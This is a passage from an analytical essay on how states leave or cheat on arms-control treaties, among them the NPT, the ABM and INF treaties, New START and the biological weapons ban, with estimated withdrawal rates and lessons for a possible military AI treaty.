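This seems the better reading. CISAC's *NPT Withdrawal* points out that North Korea's claim would have left the Security Council a single day to respond. But other governments didn't have to accept the claim, and the IAEA's board did not. *The crisis in North Korea* (Carlson, 2003) describes how the board reported North Korea to the Council on 12 February for violating obligations that still applied during the notice period. That left the Council two months before 10 April, but it passed no resolution on the matter that year. Japan's position would also bind a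 state indefinitely because of a mistake it could correct with one letter.

The members of the NPT have never settled whether North Korea is still a party. The UN's figure of 191 parties includes it. Of the UN's 193 members, all but India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have joined the treaty, and the Holy See and Palestine belong to it without being full UN members, so the total without North Korea would be 190. At a meeting of NPT members in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate in his custody so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on the table.

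Leaving North Korea's status unresolved has been convenient for the treaty's members. If they accepted its withdrawal, they would concede that a state can violate the treaty, leave and shed its obligations. If they insisted that it was still a member, they would have to explain why it could take part in meetings that decide by consensus while it tested nuclear weapons. Leaving the question open also made a deal easier to pursue. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT "at an early date", but it carried out its first nuclear test 13 months later.

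The Security Council's language has been just as ambiguous. After the 2006 test, it demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, which suggests it was still a party, and also that it return to the treaty, which suggests it had left. By then the Council was acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose binding measures. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) counts two such resolutions with sanctions, after the tests of 2006 and 2009. The Acronym Institute argues that the Council could have acted sooner, because its power to respond to a threat to peace did not end with the notice period. But the Council needed agreement among its permanent members, and they apparently reached it only after a test.

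### How pressure on Iran built up

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in a deal with six other countries, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

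The United States left that deal in 2018. Everyone's obligations under the NPT stayed the same, but Iran lost much of what it had gained by accepting the extra limits. *Bargaining Short of the Bomb* (Kwong, 2025) describes how Iran then exceeded those limits in stages, first by growing its stockpile past the cap and then by enriching uranium far beyond the permitted level.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The UK government (2026) says the finding concerned questions that Iran had failed to answer for more than six years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, which let its Supreme National Security Council decide when to resume. In September UN sanctions on Iran returned through "snapback", a procedure in the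 2015 nuclear deal that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

Talks between Iran and the United States resumed in early 2026. After the third round, on 26 February, the Omani mediator said a deal was "within our reach", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Two days later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate. *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (Davenport, 2026) reported that both violated the ceasefire. The deadline passed on 17 August without a deal.

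On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against. Either can veto a Council resolution, so the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act.

### Iran's threats to leave

Iranian politicians have responded to many of these events by proposing to leave the NPT. Members of parliament debated withdrawal bills around 2020 but enacted none, according to TRT World. In September 2025, shortly before the UN sanctions returned, parliament took up an emergency bill (Iran International, *Iran's parliament to debate urgent bill on quitting NPT*, 2025). Malek Shariati introduced another on 28 March 2026, a month into the war (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026). His bill would take Iran out of the treaty, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 deal and support new agreements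 on peaceful nuclear technology with partner countries. Even if parliament passed it, the Guardian Council could veto it.

By 23 November there were several such bills. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security commission, said parliament would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). The foreign ministry said the same day that Iran remained a member and had not decided to leave, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). The bills have no effect under the treaty, because its three-month notice period would begin only when Iran notified the other members and the Security Council.

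Kwong interprets the threats as bargaining. Iran could first threaten to leave in order to win relief from sanctions or restraint by Israel. If that failed, it could give formal notice and use the three-month deadline to extract concessions. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and got the Agreed Framework. Iran could even complete its withdrawal and then demand concessions for coming back, though Kwong doubts this would work, because few governments would trust it to keep a new bargain.

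Iranian officials have said much that supports this interpretation. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran's decision on leaving the treaty would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that he also set out Iran's conditions for ending the war, including the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade.

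Iran has stayed in the treaty even when others ignored its threats to leave. Senior officials had indicated that it would leave if the UN sanctions returned, but it stayed when they did. It also stayed after the attack in February 2026, and sent five working papers to the treaty's review conference. Each threat that Iran fails to carry out presumably makes the next less convincing, and none has visibly stopped an attack or brought lasting relief from sanctions.

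Leaving the treaty could seriously harm Iran. Analysts interviewed for DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) expect other governments to see an announcement of withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted a bomb, or at least the option of building one. Israel and the United States would then have three months to consider another attack. Leaving might also complicate Russia's help with the Bushehr power station. According to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), one Iranian member of parliament said that senior officials had given instructions not to leave, and that Iran should do so only once it had a nuclear weapon. He may not speak for the government, but his reasoning appears to be that a state without a nuclear weapon is in most danger between announcing that it will leave and being able to defend itself with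 one.

Other observers see the crisis as a failure of the treaty. Perkovich (2026) argues in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime* that the American exit from the 2015 deal "cracked the brittle foundation" of the system built on the NPT. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, blames the attacks for a loss of confidence in safeguards. The argument is serious, because Iran limited its programme and admitted inspectors, yet the United States abandoned the deal and then bombed sites under safeguards. Governments deciding how much their membership is worth will notice that North Korea left, built weapons and has not suffered a comparable attack.

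Iran's critics reply that it had been violating its safeguards agreement for years before the first attack. The NPT also contains no promise to protect its members from war. Both points are fair, but neither makes membership more attractive to an Iranian government that expects to be attacked whether it stays or leaves.

Both interpretations can be true, since Iran can be using the threat for leverage while getting less and less from the treaty. The other members are also getting less from Iran's membership. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify what had happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). DW puts this stock at about 440 kilograms, enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent needed for weapons.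 Davenport saw no concerted effort to rebuild the programme as of September, so Iran may well be keeping its central promise, but nobody outside the country can be sure.

### States that never joined, cheated or gave up weapons

North Korea and Iran are only two of the states that tested the treaty, and most of the others never gave notice.

| State | Relationship with the NPT | What happened to its weapons or programme |
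|---|---|---|
| India, Israel, Pakistan | Never joined | All three built nuclear weapons |
| Iraq | Member, with a secret programme | Inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Libya | Member, with a secret programme | Gave it up in 2003 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Tested a weapon in 2006 |
| Iran | Member since 1970, has repeatedly threatened to leave | No known weapon |
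| South Africa | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its weapons | Had built six |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Joined in 1993–94 | Sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia |

India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, so they broke no promise under it. Their absence shows the limits of a voluntary treaty, because governments serious about keeping the option of a bomb could decline to sign.

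Iraq and Libya show why a government that wants a forbidden weapon may prefer to stay in the treaty. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraqi scientists worked on a weapons programme elsewhere on the same site. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from a Pakistani-led smuggling network. Withdrawing would have drawn attention to both programmes and gained neither country much, since inspectors were not finding the hidden work. War exposed Iraq's programme. Libya gave up its own after secret negotiations with the United States and Britain, when sanctions were hurting its economy and the Americans had just invaded Iraq.

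South Africa decided to dismantle its bombs as the war in neighbouring Angola was winding down and apartheid was ending, and it joined the NPT afterwards. The treaty can't have caused that decision by itself, but it let South Africa prove what it had done, because inspectors could check its records and material. Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory when it became independent, though Moscow controlled their use. It joined the NPT as part of a settlement in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022.

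Future governments may care more about what happened to these states afterwards than about the terms they accepted. Libya's ruler was overthrown and killed in 2011, during a rebellion that NATO supported from the air. It is far from certain that a nuclear programme would have saved him, or that Ukraine could have turned the warheads it gave up into a usable deterrent. But the examples make it harder to persuade a threatened government that giving up a weapon will leave it safer.

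### How often members leave

A simple exit rate is the number of departures divided by the total years of membership across all states. The treaty needed 43 ratifications to take effect in March 1970. VOA reported 188 members in April 2003, when North Korea's notice period ended, and there are 191 now. The total years of membership before 2003 depend on how quickly the other states joined, so the table below uses three assumptions about that pace.

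| Membership from 1970 to 2003 | Member-years before April 2003 | Member-years since | Total | Exits per member-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at 43 until the end | 1,400 | 4,500 | 5,900 | 0.017% |
| Grew steadily from 43 to 188 | 3,800 | 4,500 | 8,300 | 0.012% |
| Stood at 188 from the start | 6,200 | 4,500 | 10,700 | 0.009% |

Both extreme assumptions are false, but they show that the withdrawal rate can't be far from 0.01 per cent per member per year. Many states joined early, so the true number of member-years is probably a little above the middle figure. At the middle rate, a treaty with 191 members would lose one about every 43 years.

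A rate based on a single event is very uncertain. If states leave independently and at a constant rate, one departure in 8,300 member-years is consistent with anything from one exit every eight years to one every 1,700 years. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Kwong warns that an Iranian exit might lead other states in the region to leave, and Saudi Arabia has said it will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

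The larger problem with the exit rate is that most members never tried to build a bomb. Every year that Iceland or Fiji stays in the NPT lowers the rate, although neither country was going to build nuclear weapons anyway. Sceptics care about states with a motive to leave. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran are the clearest examples of states that ran serious weapons programmes while they belonged to the treaty, and of these only North Korea left. Iran denies having had a programme, but the IAEA believes it had an organised effort until 2003.

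These states spent roughly 75 years between them as members with active programmes. One exit in that time is a rate of about 1.3 per cent a year, around a hundred times the rate of 0.01 per cent for all members. The exact figure depends on when each programme began and on whether to include smaller efforts by other members, such as Syria. Including them would lower the rate, but it would remain far above the rate for all members.

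This narrower count may also be unfair to the treaty because it leaves out any governments that membership persuaded never to start a programme, which would be the treaty's greatest successes. West Germany is a possible example, given how hard it negotiated over the terms. A list of cases can't show how common such successes are, so researchers have to compare members statistically with similar states outside the treaty.

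### The failed Review Conference of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace much of the final impasse to one sentence stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the text forward.

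The members also disagreed about whether the five recognised nuclear powers are keeping their Article VI promise to negotiate disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, argues that none of them can credibly claim to be complying. For the first time since 1972, no agreement limits the size of the American and Russian arsenals, and none of the nuclear-armed states is negotiating reductions.

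The five would dispute this. The United States told the conference that it had proposed talks among all of them, and it criticised China's nuclear build-up. China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibility onto others. It evidently meant the United States, although by most estimates Russia has slightly more warheads. Governments can usually blame each other for the lack of progress because Article VI sets no deadline and requires negotiation rather than any particular reduction.

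Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament measures from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version no longer mentioned a successor to New START or criticised the expansion of arsenals. A reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons was also gone. China and the United States had affirmed that principle together in 2024, so its removal from even a non-binding text is rather discouraging.

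A failed review conference doesn't weaken anyone's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out. No state left after the failures of 2015 and 2022, so a failed conference is a poor predictor of withdrawal. It is harder to dismiss her warning that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep theirs.

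### How much of this applies to military AI

The NPT's record is mostly one of powerful states restraining weaker ones. Sanctions and the fear of attack have helped keep Iran from giving notice of withdrawal, but nobody could threaten the United States or China in the same way. The treaty comes closest to restraining such countries through the five nuclear powers' disarmament promise, the part of the bargain that members complain about most.

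A treaty on military AI would also be harder to enforce. Permanent members of the Security Council have shielded other countries, as China shielded North Korea in 1993, so they would be very unlikely to let the Council act against themselves.

These cases suggest that an AI treaty is more likely to fail because a member blocks inspections than because it formally withdraws. Iran has reminded the IAEA that information about its programme must stay confidential, and it refuses to discuss resuming inspections while the United States threatens to bomb its facilities. Iran may have other things to hide, but it faces the same trade-off between transparency and security that kept Iraq from cooperating fully before 2003. A government could refuse inspections of its targeting software for the same reason and remain a member for years while nobody checked what it was doing. It would keep the benefits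 of membership and give its rivals no clear date on which to respond.

If negotiators do want an exit rate for an AI treaty, the estimate depends heavily on which NPT members they use for comparison. Suppose China, Russia and the United States belong to such a treaty for 20 years, or 60 member-years in total. The chance that at least one of them leaves is 0.7 per cent at the NPT's overall rate of 0.012 per cent a year, and about 55 per cent at the rate for members with weapons programmes. The higher figure is a weak basis for a forecast because it rests on a single departure by a small, isolated country. But the lower one is based mostly on states that never tried to build nuclear weapons, whereas all three of these powers are already working on military AI.

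## How the great powers have left arms treaties

The great powers' own treaties are a closer comparison for military AI than the NPT because they limited weapons that these states already had or were about to build. Six of those agreements have ended for at least one of the main rivals. China has left none, but it has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal.

| Treaty | What it covered | Who left | Notice | Exit took effect |
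|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Tonnage and size of battleships and aircraft carriers | Japan | Two years, from December 1934 | December 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | United States | Six months, from December 2001 | June 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States | Six months, from February 2019 | August 2019 |
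| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty (1990) | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons | Russia | 150 days, in 2007 for a suspension and in 2023 for withdrawal | December 2007 and November 2023 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Right to fly unarmed observation aircraft over other members | United States, then Russia | Six months, from May 2020 and June 2021 | November 2020 and December 2021 |
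| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Neither, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | None | Expired in February 2026 |

Every state that formally withdrew gave the notice its treaty required. The other parties then had at least five months to persuade it to stay, but none of the withdrawing states took back its notice.

### Japan and the naval treaties

Under the Washington treaty, Japan could have six tons of battleships for every ten that Britain and the United States each had. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes this ratio as one the two larger navies imposed for their own advantage. But the treaty also limited fortified bases, which made it harder for anyone to attack across the Pacific.

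By 1934 Japan was demanding naval equality with Britain and the United States, arguing that permanent inferiority threatened its security and insulted its standing. When they refused, it gave notice that it would withdraw. By then, officers in Tokyo who hated the treaties had driven out most of the admirals who had defended them.

The Japanese navy wanted battleships far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. It expected the United States to be slow to match them, because American warships had to fit through the Panama Canal. Designers were working on the roughly 64,000-ton Yamato class before the notice period ended, and construction of the first ship began within a year after the treaty expired.

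Japan then lost the race it had started, and would have been far better off with the ratio it had rejected as humiliating. In 1940 the American Congress voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70 per cent. Japan's navy was roughly 70 per cent as large as the American one in 1941, and its planners expected the figure to drop to about 30 per cent by 1944, which was one of their reasons for attacking when they did.

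In March 1935 Germany announced conscription, openly breaching the Treaty of Versailles without giving notice. Britain responded by agreeing to a German navy 35 per cent the size of its own. Hitler renounced that agreement too, four months before he invaded Poland.

### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty, as amended in 1974, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to protecting one site each, with no more than 100 interceptors. With so little defence, neither could expect to survive a nuclear war it started.

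President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying it prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue states". He did not accuse Russia of cheating. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, notes that Russia was complying, and that the Soviet Union had corrected an earlier violation, a badly placed radar at Krasnoyarsk. Perkovich thinks the decision also reflected a long-held hope that defence could beat attack, despite the physics and the cost. Bush's predecessor, Bill Clinton, had faced much the same missile threat and stayed in the treaty.

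The United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska two days after its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect in 2002. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors, which might stop a few North Korean missiles but not a large Russian attack.

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 had little immediate effect. Russia renounced START II, a treaty on missiles with multiple warheads, but that treaty had never entered into force. Russia had also just signed a new agreement with the United States on warhead numbers, and both arsenals kept shrinking for more than a decade. The later effects are disputed. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and presented them as Russia's answer to American missile defence. Perkovich expects China to give American defences as one reason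 for its own build-up. But both governments have an interest in blaming the United States for weapons they may have wanted anyway.

### The United States, Russia and the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia later deployed. Russia denied the accusation and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles.

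The Trump administration's legal reason for leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 was a Russian missile that it said violated the treaty. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build hundreds of missiles in the banned range. American commanders wanted similar missiles in Asia.

The United States tested a ground-launched missile of a type banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty 16 days after the treaty ended in August 2019. Engineers could prepare in advance because the treaty banned possession and flight tests but not research. Fielding such missiles took much longer, and the US Army first sent a launcher for them to Asia in April 2024. Russia, which had offered a moratorium on deployments, declared in August 2025 that it no longer felt bound by that moratorium.

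Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. He concludes more generally that a state will become interested in cheating on or leaving a treaty that increasingly disadvantages it. This suggests that better inspections alone wouldn't have saved the treaty, though it doesn't excuse the violation. The inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

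### Conventional forces and Open Skies

The CFE Treaty limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the former Soviet bloc could keep in Europe. Its members destroyed more than 50,000 of these weapons. They agreed on an updated treaty in 1999, but NATO countries refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova.

Russia cited that refusal and NATO's enlargement as its reasons for suspending the treaty in 2007. The treaty had no procedure for suspension, so Russia followed the rule for withdrawal and gave 150 days' notice. It was already below most of its ceilings, but suspension freed it from inspections and from special limits on its forces near the Caucasus. Eight months later it was at war with Georgia. Russia formally withdrew in 2023, more than a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, and the NATO members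 responded by suspending the treaty as well.

The Open Skies Treaty was a transparency measure that let members photograph each other's territory from the air, but it did not limit weapons. The United States left because Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Leaving brought almost no military benefit beyond the money saved on replacing two old aircraft, and European allies, who had fewer satellites, objected. Russia's exit took effect a year later, about ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine, although commercial satellites exposed its troop build-up anyway.

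### New START's suspension and expiry

Russia's conduct under New START fits sceptics' predictions less well than any other case, at least at first. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* interprets this as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Before the pandemic, inspectors made eighteen visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, and they never returned. Russia also stopped sharing data about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Yet it kept to the treaty's numerical limits, apparently because it wanted political leverage more than extra warheads.

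In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump called the offer a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The day after the treaty lapsed, the American official Thomas DiNanno complained that it had not covered Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons, and that China's arsenal was growing fast. He also said the United States could deploy warheads it had in storage. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said it was being "grossly violated", according to DW (2026).

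States can keep to a treaty's limits after it expires. When the first agreement on offensive missiles, SALT I, expired in 1977, both superpowers said they would continue to observe it, and they mostly kept to its unratified successor until 1986. Something similar may have begun in 2026, when Russia's foreign minister told parliament six days after New START expired that Russia would stay within the treaty's limits for as long as the United States did. But neither side can now inspect the other. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could win a race to load more warheads onto existing missiles.

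There was still no replacement by early December. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three already belong to a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France that has met since 2010 without producing any arms control. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said he saw no grounds for saying that talks on nuclear arms control would resume (RIA Novosti).

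China's position helps explain the impasse. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump said China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". An equal ceiling would let China keep building, while a freeze would leave it permanently behind, much as the naval ratio left Japan.

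### The European exits from the landmine convention

Smaller states have also left arms treaties because of a great power. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the landmine convention, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions. The five governments said that the threat from Russia had grown and that their armies needed every available means to slow an invasion.

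Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. The five states had therefore accepted a limit that their most likely enemy rejected, which seemed reasonable when an invasion looked unlikely. Finland hesitated for years before joining in 2012, and then destroyed about a million mines.

These exits show that countries can quickly leave a humanitarian ban once they feel threatened. More than 150 countries remain, including Norway, which also borders Russia, so the exits don't show that the stigma has vanished. The five that left did so while still at peace, and they promised to keep obeying the laws of war. Ukraine, already at war, could not lawfully leave, so it announced that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension either.

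A ban on autonomous weapons could face the same difficulty. Countries near Russia would be asked to give up a cheap way of defending a long border, probably without Russia agreeing to do the same.

### Why these states left

Most of the exits had several causes, and the reason a government announced was not always the most important one.

| Cause | Cases where it mattered most | Cases where it mattered little |
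|---|---|---|
| An alleged violation | INF, Open Skies | ABM, the naval treaties |
| A third power outside the treaty | INF and New START (China), ABM (North Korea and Iran) | Open Skies |
| New technology | ABM | CFE, Open Skies |
| A change of government | ABM, INF, Open Skies, the naval treaties | CFE |
| A short-term military gain | The naval treaties, landmines, Russia's cheating on INF | Open Skies, Russia's suspension of New START |

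Changes of government deserve more weight than officials give them when explaining withdrawals. Bush left the ABM Treaty, which Clinton had kept. Barack Obama's administration stayed in the INF Treaty for more than two years after accusing Russia of violating it, and stayed in the Open Skies Treaty despite knowing about the restrictions on flights. Trump left both. The facts had also changed somewhat by the time of each withdrawal. Perkovich argues that American politicians now lose more at home by compromising with an adversary than they can hope to gain from a deal.

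He also observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them, and suggests that governments without a free press or rival parties find cheating less risky. The contrast is useful but oversimplified, since Russia has also formally left two treaties. If it roughly holds, an AI treaty would need to protect the United States against secret violations and China or Russia against American withdrawal after the next election.

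Japan best fits the sceptics' claim about short-term gains. It gave up a tolerable long-term position for a few years' head start with larger ships. Russia's banned missile also fits, as do the five states' withdrawals from the landmine treaty, although those states were reacting to danger rather than seeking a lead.

The ABM case supports a different claim. The United States was ahead and wanted to be free to use its advantage, but its goal was distant and it waited years for a modest defence, so its attitude is better described as confidence than impatience. The United States sought a real military gain by leaving the INF Treaty, but only after Russia had cheated for years. Open Skies counts against the sceptics' explanation because leaving it brought so little. So does Russia's conduct from 2023 to 2026, when it had escaped inspection but, as far as outsiders could tell, still kept to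 New START's limits.

How long these treaties lasted also counts against the sceptics' view. Japan observed the main battleship limits for over a decade, and the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, through several changes of leader on both sides. But none of the six lasted indefinitely once a party came to believe that the balance had turned against it.

### Limits that have lasted

No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, six years after Russia. Some members have broken the ban, including Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining, and Russia, which Perkovich notes has used them to assassinate people. But no great power is known to have rebuilt an arsenal for the battlefield. Chemical weapons are of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and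 states with nuclear weapons or precise missiles have better ways to threaten an enemy.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would extend the 1963 ban to underground tests, but it can't take effect until several more states ratify it, including China and the United States. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, Russia's last acknowledged test was in 1990, the United States' in 1992 and China's in 1996. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors would detect any sizeable explosion, and a country that tested would free its rivals to do the same. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, far more than any other country, so it had good reason to want everyone to stop.

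The restraint on nuclear testing is now under strain. Trump ordered preparations for testing in October 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing. Very small explosions are hard to detect, so a state could break the rule against testing without anyone else being sure it had.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It has no inspectors, and a member can leave with a year's notice and no explanation. None has, probably mainly because orbiting warheads were never attractive. They pass over their targets only at certain times and cost more than warheads on missiles. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send a warhead partly around the Earth, but the American government decided that this was legal because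 the warhead would come down before completing an orbit. The ban may soon face a harder test, because in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it.

These cases change the estimate of how often great powers leave. Since 1972 the United States and Russia (or the Soviet Union) have spent a combined total of about 250 years as parties to the five more recent treaties in the first table and have withdrawn five times, a rate of 2 per cent a year. Adding the NPT, the 1963 test ban and the bans on chemical, biological and orbital weapons brings the total to about 770 years and lowers the rate to 0.65 per cent. Over the 60 member-years of the imaginary AI treaty between China, Russia and the United States, the chance of at least one exit would be about 70 per cent at the higher rate and 32 per cent at the lower one.

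The right estimate for an AI treaty depends on which group of treaties it would resemble. The first group contains limits on weapons that armed forces valued, and the second also includes several limits on weapons they could do without. Both estimates assume that exits are independent, although three of the five happened between 2019 and 2021.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Counting withdrawals can also greatly overstate how well a treaty is working, because a state can secretly violate a treaty without leaving it. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three official sponsors. By then the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which made vaccines and other civilian products while secretly developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider biological weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of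 people.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed it. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

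Throughout those years the Soviet Union remained a member in good standing. To leave, it would have had to give three months' notice and explain its decision publicly, and the United States might have responded by restarting the programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. By staying, the Soviet Union could arm while the United States did not, which is the best outcome for a player in the prisoner's dilemma. But it gained very little for its effort, because its weapons couldn't deter countries that didn't know about them.

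That last point is less reassuring for military AI, because secret targeting software would be useful on the first day of a war even if it had never deterred anyone.

### When rivals sign at all

The treaties that great powers left or broke were unusual, because states rarely agree to control arms at all. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. This broad count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, as well as bargains between equals.

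Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to sign arms treaties when they become unsure of each other, and that political upheaval inside one of the countries often causes this doubt. A rival can't tell whether a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests will change a government's foreign policy, so it becomes less confident in whatever it believed before.

When states begin to doubt their beliefs about each other, the kind of agreement they sign depends on what they believed before. States that were fairly sure of each other had no need for a formal agreement, and now "hedge" by signing one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expected each other to cheat saw no point in an agreement. Doubt gives them a reason to try one, which Vaynman calls "risking", but only with intrusive inspections in case their old suspicion was right.

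To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an arms race is worth 1 to a state, mutual restraint is worth 5, and being cheated without monitoring is worth −8. Light monitoring lowers the state's payoff by 0.2 but reduces the loss from being cheated to 4. Intrusive monitoring lowers the payoff by 1 but reduces that loss to 0.

| Chance that the rival complies | Race | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring |
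|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **1.0** | −6.7 | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.3 | **1.5** |
| 90% | 1.0 | 3.7 | **3.9** | 3.5 |
| 98% | 1.0 | **4.7** | 4.6 | 3.9 |

A state that thinks its rival is 10 per cent likely to comply with a treaty prefers to race. If a new leader raises that estimate to 50 per cent, the state will accept a treaty with strict inspections, even if it doesn't believe that the rival has reformed.

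Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, on which the book is based, tested the idea on agreements signed between 1816 and 2007. Changes of leadership and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after allowing for other influences. The kind of monitoring depended on the two states' past relations, as the theory predicts.

Her main case is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had doubts about a president weakened by scandal and his party's defeat in the 1986 elections. The two sides signed the treaty three months later. It included inspections that neither would have considered worthwhile when it was certain the other was hostile.

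The theory explains why rivals sign treaties, but not how long they comply. Political change brought about the INF Treaty and later helped to end it. A state that takes a risk on a new leader also takes a risk on that leader's successors, and the American record on the ABM and INF treaties suggests that the successors are the greater risk.

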